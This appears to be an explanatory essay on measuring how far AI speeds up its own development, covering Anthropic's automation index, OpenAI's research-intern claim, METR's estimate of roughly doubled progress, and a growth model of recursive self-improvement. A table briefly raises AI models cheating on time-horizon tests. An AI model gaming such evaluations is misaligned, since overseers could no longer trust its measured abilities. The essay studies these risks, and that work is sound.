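In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an estimate of how far AI had taken over their research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

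Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes a later METR study of the company, which also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants.

Anthropic has defined "leads", so a forecaster could predict when the index will pass 50%. The definition still has borderline cases, since someone must decide when direction is "close" and when an instruction is "high-level". Anthropic had its own models decide, using Slack messages and other internal records. The models might give AI too much credit, or the ratings might change because staff write about their work differently. Outsiders could check a random sample of the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives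 over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about as much access to its internal data as its employees have.

Even if every task were rated perfectly, the index would measure the share of work that AI leads, not how much more work gets done. Suppose a team does 100 tasks and AI leads one of them. The team then has AI do 34 small extra tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. If every task counts equally, AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, though it has taken over none of the other 99. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so such work could explain some of the index's rise.

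OpenAI announced that it had met the goal it set in October 2025 of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

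That doesn't prove the announcement wrong, because human interns need help too. But OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged that it had met it, and the definition is loose enough that a critic could have looked at the same records and disagreed. The success rates are open to dispute too, because an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 45 of 100 tasks succeeded, 15 failed and 40 were uncertain, the success rate would be 75% without the uncertain tasks, but 45% if they had all failed.

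Both companies also compare the hours that agents and people work, but in different ways. OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic work six times as many hours as the employees directing them. Because the comparisons differ, these figures don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets OpenAI's figure as a measure of how much work the company hands over to agents. The figure doesn't mean that agents replace three researchers each day.

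Handing work over to AI takes time as well. Business Today reports that the share of AI sessions at Anthropic used for setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a human. If people slow the work that much, doubling the number of agents might add little.

The two companies do use some of the same terms. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into those categories and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what they produced. If Anthropic broke its index down by the same categories, readers could see whether the 26% included any planning or was mostly code.

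### Questions that someone could settle

Each of these measures suggests a question for forecasters, but the questions are not equally easy to settle:

| Question | What would settle it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Will a model make Anthropic's training code 100 times as fast by the end of 2027? | Anthropic runs its usual test | Whether Anthropic keeps publishing the results |
| Will a model's time horizon exceed 100 hours by then? | METR tests it on longer tasks | How to count cheating |
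| Will the authors of an unpublished paper accept an agent's version of it? | Another shadow evaluation | Which papers, and how many attempts |
| Will Claude lead half of Anthropic's AI research by August 2027? | The index | Whether outsiders would agree with the ratings |
| Will OpenAI have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028? | OpenAI says so | Nearly everything |
| How much more do AI researchers produce with AI? | A controlled experiment at an AI company | Whether people would work without AI, and how to measure output |

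A question-writer can fix most of the gaps in the first four rows by adding a sentence to the resolution criteria. For example, the criteria for shadow evaluations could require that at least five out of ten papers be accepted, with one attempt at each. Anyone with enough money and willing authors could then run the test without access to a company's records.

OpenAI could make its goal for 2028 just as clear if, before announcing a result, it published the tasks, the required success rate and the amount of human help allowed. Testing for Cotra's milestone of adequacy, at which AIs make some progress alone, would require a trial without human help. None of these measures includes such a trial.

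The question about researchers' output is harder to fix. People won't give up AI for a month just because the criteria are better, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to require it. So researchers can now say fairly precisely which tasks AI completes, but they can't say as precisely how much more people produce as a result.

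## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

An AI company can measure how fast its models improve even if it can't measure how much its researchers produce. It tests every model it builds, so it can compare this year's gains with last year's. If the gains have grown, AI capabilities are improving faster, which is the last claim in the chain. But the comparison doesn't show whether AI caused the change, or whether better AI will speed up progress further.

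### When progress feeds on itself

A simple economic model shows what runaway progress would require. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour, whether it comes from people or from AIs. The model assumes that S grows at a percentage rate of

k × L^λ × S^(−β)

The constant k only sets the units. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers repeat each other's work or wait for the same chips. β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the rate of progress, unless more labour makes up for it.

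Now suppose that AIs do the research, so that L grows in proportion to S. Each time S doubles, the extra labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, and the scarcity of ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means that the ratio

r = λ/β

is greater than 1. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion lacked a premise about the size of the gains from one generation to the next. In this model, the missing premise is that r is above 1.

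If β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes a year, later doublings take this many months:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 14.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 18.2 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 27.6 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 78.0 | 12.0 | 3.4 |

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, but if r is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Something the model leaves out, such as a limit on how good software can get, would have to end the process before then.

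AI can speed up progress a great deal even if r is below 1, because companies also add people and chips every year. Suppose r is 0.5, and hiring and new chips alone make research labour grow by 20% a year. Software growth then settles at r times the growth of labour, or 10% a year. If AI also multiplies this labour in proportion to S, software growth settles at 20% a year, because labour grows by 20% from hiring and chips and by another 20% from better AI, and half of 40% is 20%. AI has then permanently doubled the rate of progress without causing an explosion.

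So a company that doubles its pace shows that r is above 1 only if the pace then keeps rising instead of settling at the new level. In July 2026 METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a new paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself.

It's hard to estimate r from a company's history, because the company was also hiring people and buying chips while its software improved. If progress was slow one year, extra researchers may have helped little, or the remaining ideas may have been harder to find. The model also assumes that AIs do the research, but people still do much of it.

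### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about a real company comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which ended on 29 October 2026. METR compared the company's models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

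METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement also draws on evidence METR could not publish. It covers only "well-specified tasks", and METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the statistical one because METR isn't sure the index measures the right thing. Some team members disagreed with each other, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate.

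Much of the acceleration is in models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. A forecasting question about acceleration therefore has to specify which models count, and if unreleased ones do, the public can't check the answer.

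The result also depends on which index is used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks in which a model works through many steps by itself, while progress in mathematics has more effect on Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

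Even with the tasks fixed, whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the time horizon of a company's best model doubles every year, from one hour to two, four and then eight. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but it is steady if measured in doublings. "1.9 times as fast" means that Anthropic's models gained 1.9 times as many points a year on AECI. An index that spaced the high scores more closely would show a smaller acceleration for the same models.

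Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found this kind of disagreement when it studied an earlier acceleration across the industry. One of its four measures, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not recently trained their models for such restricted conditions, which may explain the result.

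### A jump or a steeper climb

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets Anthropic's scores differently, an interpretation Rodriguez discusses in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord says that after allowing for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19. METR would take 19 as the new yearly pace. Ord would put the pace at 14 and attribute the other 5 points to Mythos, which won't recur unless the company makes another unusually large leap in training. Both readings fit the past year about equally well, but they predict different scores for the next one. If the company gains 14 points that year, Ord was probably right.

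METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. That doesn't fully answer Ord, because computing power can jump by more than usual in one step while its average growth rate stays the same. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers Ord differently, pointing out that the scores were just the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That gives METR a good reason to believe in the doubling, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

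Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when METR includes other companies' models, which lowers its estimate to 1.4. Rodriguez gives two explanations that METR considers possible. First, Anthropic may have been catching up. For example, if its models used to gain 10 points a year while its rivals' gained 14, a gain of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times its own past pace but only about 1.4 times the industry's normal pace. Second, its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were, so their scores understated their abilities.

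The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test this with public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but says he came away convinced. Most of METR's own alternative analyses, which used other statistical methods or left out certain models and benchmarks, also found acceleration by a factor near two. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but the support for a full doubling is weaker because Ord's figure and the comparison with other companies both give a factor of 1.4.

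METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Mathematics may be an example of this understatement. According to Rodriguez, METR notes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, although AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

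### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Progress can accelerate without help from AI. Epoch AI dates the earlier acceleration to the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. At about the same time, companies began to use much more computing power when running models, and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. People could have made all of these changes without AI, so an acceleration is weak evidence of RSI until someone has examined the other causes.

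METR did examine them at Anthropic, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted.

Progress sped up around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which fits the explanation that AI caused the speedup. But a breakthrough in training could have made Claude better at coding and raised its other scores at the same time, even if Claude's coding had not helped researchers at all. Staff interviews help rule this out. One researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

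METR also asked whether the staff's own estimates of their productivity were consistent with a doubling, and found that they were. The model of research above shows how they could be. If doubling overall progress takes a tenfold uplift, as Cotra estimated, then 10^λ = 2, and λ is about 0.3. The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 would then make progress

12^0.3 ≈ 2.1

times as fast. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported about half that gain, and 6^0.3 is about 1.7.

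The match is less impressive than it looks. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls. With λ at 0.3, progress would still be 1.7 times as fast if the true gain were half what staff reported, so the polls fit a wide range of accelerations. The low λ also makes a runaway less likely, because r would exceed 1 only if β were below 0.3, meaning ideas became harder to find quite slowly.

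The same calculation explains how two of Anthropic's earlier figures could both be right. Kwa had argued that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive, by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66 even if AI helped more with unimportant code. Anthropic had said that AI's effect on its research and development as a whole was "well short of" a doubling. METR (2026) considers the two claims compatible. If researchers get 2.5 times as much done and λ is 0.3, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa acknowledges that the researchers' gain could be smaller than he calculated, since AI may write longer code than people do, and researchers may produce code that they enjoy making but that adds nothing to their research.

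None of this is full RSI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarising METR's findings. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

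### Will the pace keep rising?

METR looked for anything that might stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, including a shortage of data, new ideas for algorithms, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It still concludes that even faster acceleration is a significant risk.

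This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that bottlenecks will keep research from speeding up, but only for one company over one year. It also doesn't establish that r is above 1, because ideas can become steadily harder to find without anyone noticing a sudden bottleneck. METR saw no strong diminishing returns either, but if r were 0.7, each doubling would take only 23% longer than the last, and Anthropic's data are too noisy to reveal such a difference. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is wider than that, and it covers only the average pace over a year, so it can't show whether the pace rose during that year.

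If the speed-up kept climbing, Rodriguez writes, two years of progress in one year would become two years of progress in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. Each step halves the time, which is a much faster acceleration than in the example where r was 1.2. This is possible, but METR's data cover only one change of pace, which isn't enough to tell whether others will follow. Even if later figures keep rising, someone will have to check that the company has not simply bought far more chips.

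### What Anthropic's own reports left out

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed, but said the report's evidence was not enough to establish this.

Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

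METR's most important criticism was that the February report had missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and dangerously, before automating all of it. In effect, the report had tested for full RSI and ignored partial RSI. A company that checks only whether AI can replace its researchers could double its pace of research and still report no change.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Rodriguez quotes the statement in the company's August 2026 report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

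The sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would also have been true if progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1, so readers couldn't tell how close the figure was to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had seen both the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic could have prevented this by publishing its best estimate with a margin of error.

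METR's list of publications, *Updates*, dates this second review to 5 November 2026, the same day METR published its assessment of Anthropic. That assessment also has gaps, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report of about 100 pages. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defended them on commercial grounds and repeated the company's worry about helping other developers.

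If METR's conclusions are right, that worry is serious, since a guide to faster AI research could make the risks worse. But redacting the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR itself says this reliance is far greater than ideal. METR has some independence because it is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A government could let a second team see the unredacted evidence without publishing it. Thezvi goes further and wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

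### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

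When METR's assessment came out, Cotra compared it with the policy. She works at METR but was describing her colleagues' project. Thezvi quotes her conclusion that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Yet Anthropic's September document on Claude Opus 5.5 had given the speed-up only as "at least" 1.5.

A factor of two sounds exact, but someone has to decide what to compare with what. One choice is to compare the pace now with the pace before October 2025, whatever caused the change. Another is to count only the part of the increase that AI caused. METR's estimate of 1.9 means an increase of 0.9 times the old pace. If AI is responsible for 80% of that, AI alone has raised the pace to

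1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times its old level. A third choice is to compare the pace now with what it would be now if nobody at Anthropic used AI. Other causes account for the remaining 20% of the increase, so without AI the pace would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times its old level, and AI makes the company 1.9/1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast.

| What someone compares | Best estimate | Across METR's 95% interval |
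|---|---|---|
| The pace now with the pace before October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| The same, counting only the increase due to AI | 1.7 | 1.4–2.4 |
| The pace now with the pace now if nobody used AI | 1.6 | 1.4–2.1 |

The last two rows treat the 80% as certain, so the true ranges are wider. If only AI's contribution counts, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times its old level for AI alone to have doubled it. Anthropic was probably still below that level in October 2026. On the first reading, it was about to cross the threshold or had just crossed it.

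Someone could also argue that the last row is too low. METR's team had expected diminishing returns to make any large acceleration difficult. If ideas had become so much harder to find that Anthropic's pace without AI would have fallen to 90% of its old level, AI would have made the company 1.9/0.9 ≈ 2.1 times as fast, and the company would have crossed the line on this comparison too. But nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without AI, which is also why Cotra's milestones were hard to score.

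The result also depends on the period over which progress is measured. If the pace rose steadily over a year from 1.5 to 2.3 times its old level, it would average 1.9 times. The company would have made less than two years' worth of progress at the old pace, but it would end the year working at more than double that pace. A rule meant to prepare for danger should probably use the latest pace, because waiting for a full year's results would delay preparations until the faster progress had already happened.

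This resembles the dispute over AGI, because people can accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether the event has occurred. But the readings of Anthropic's line are much closer together than the definitions of AGI. If the company's pace rose to three times its old level, the three comparisons in the table would give 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1, all above the line. If it were only 1.2 times the old level, all three would be below the line. The disagreement is about a borderline case, so a modest further acceleration would settle it, whereas an AI could outperform people at most paid work for decades without meeting Chollet's definition of AGI.

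METR's assessment also changed the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's mind about acceleration. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. The scenario *AI 2027* had predicted a speed-up as large as METR's estimate for early 2027, a few months too late if METR is right. METR's estimate could count against both forecasts because they gave numbers. Greenblatt also called the result a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. A doubled pace is not enough to support that conclusion, which also depends on how much further the pace will rise.

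McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic then said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold in its policy. It based this on how fast its research was already moving and on what it expected from its next models, so the statement is partly a forecast.

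Anthropic had a reason to say it had crossed the threshold, since investors might like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, and a reason not to, since it would then have to take the precautions it promised. Unlike OpenAI under its agreement with Microsoft, it had no partner with an opposing interest to dispute its interpretation. Its admission is therefore better evidence of what it believes than of whether every reasonable reading of the policy is satisfied. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic didn't say in the filing what it will do next, only that it is evaluating the implications.
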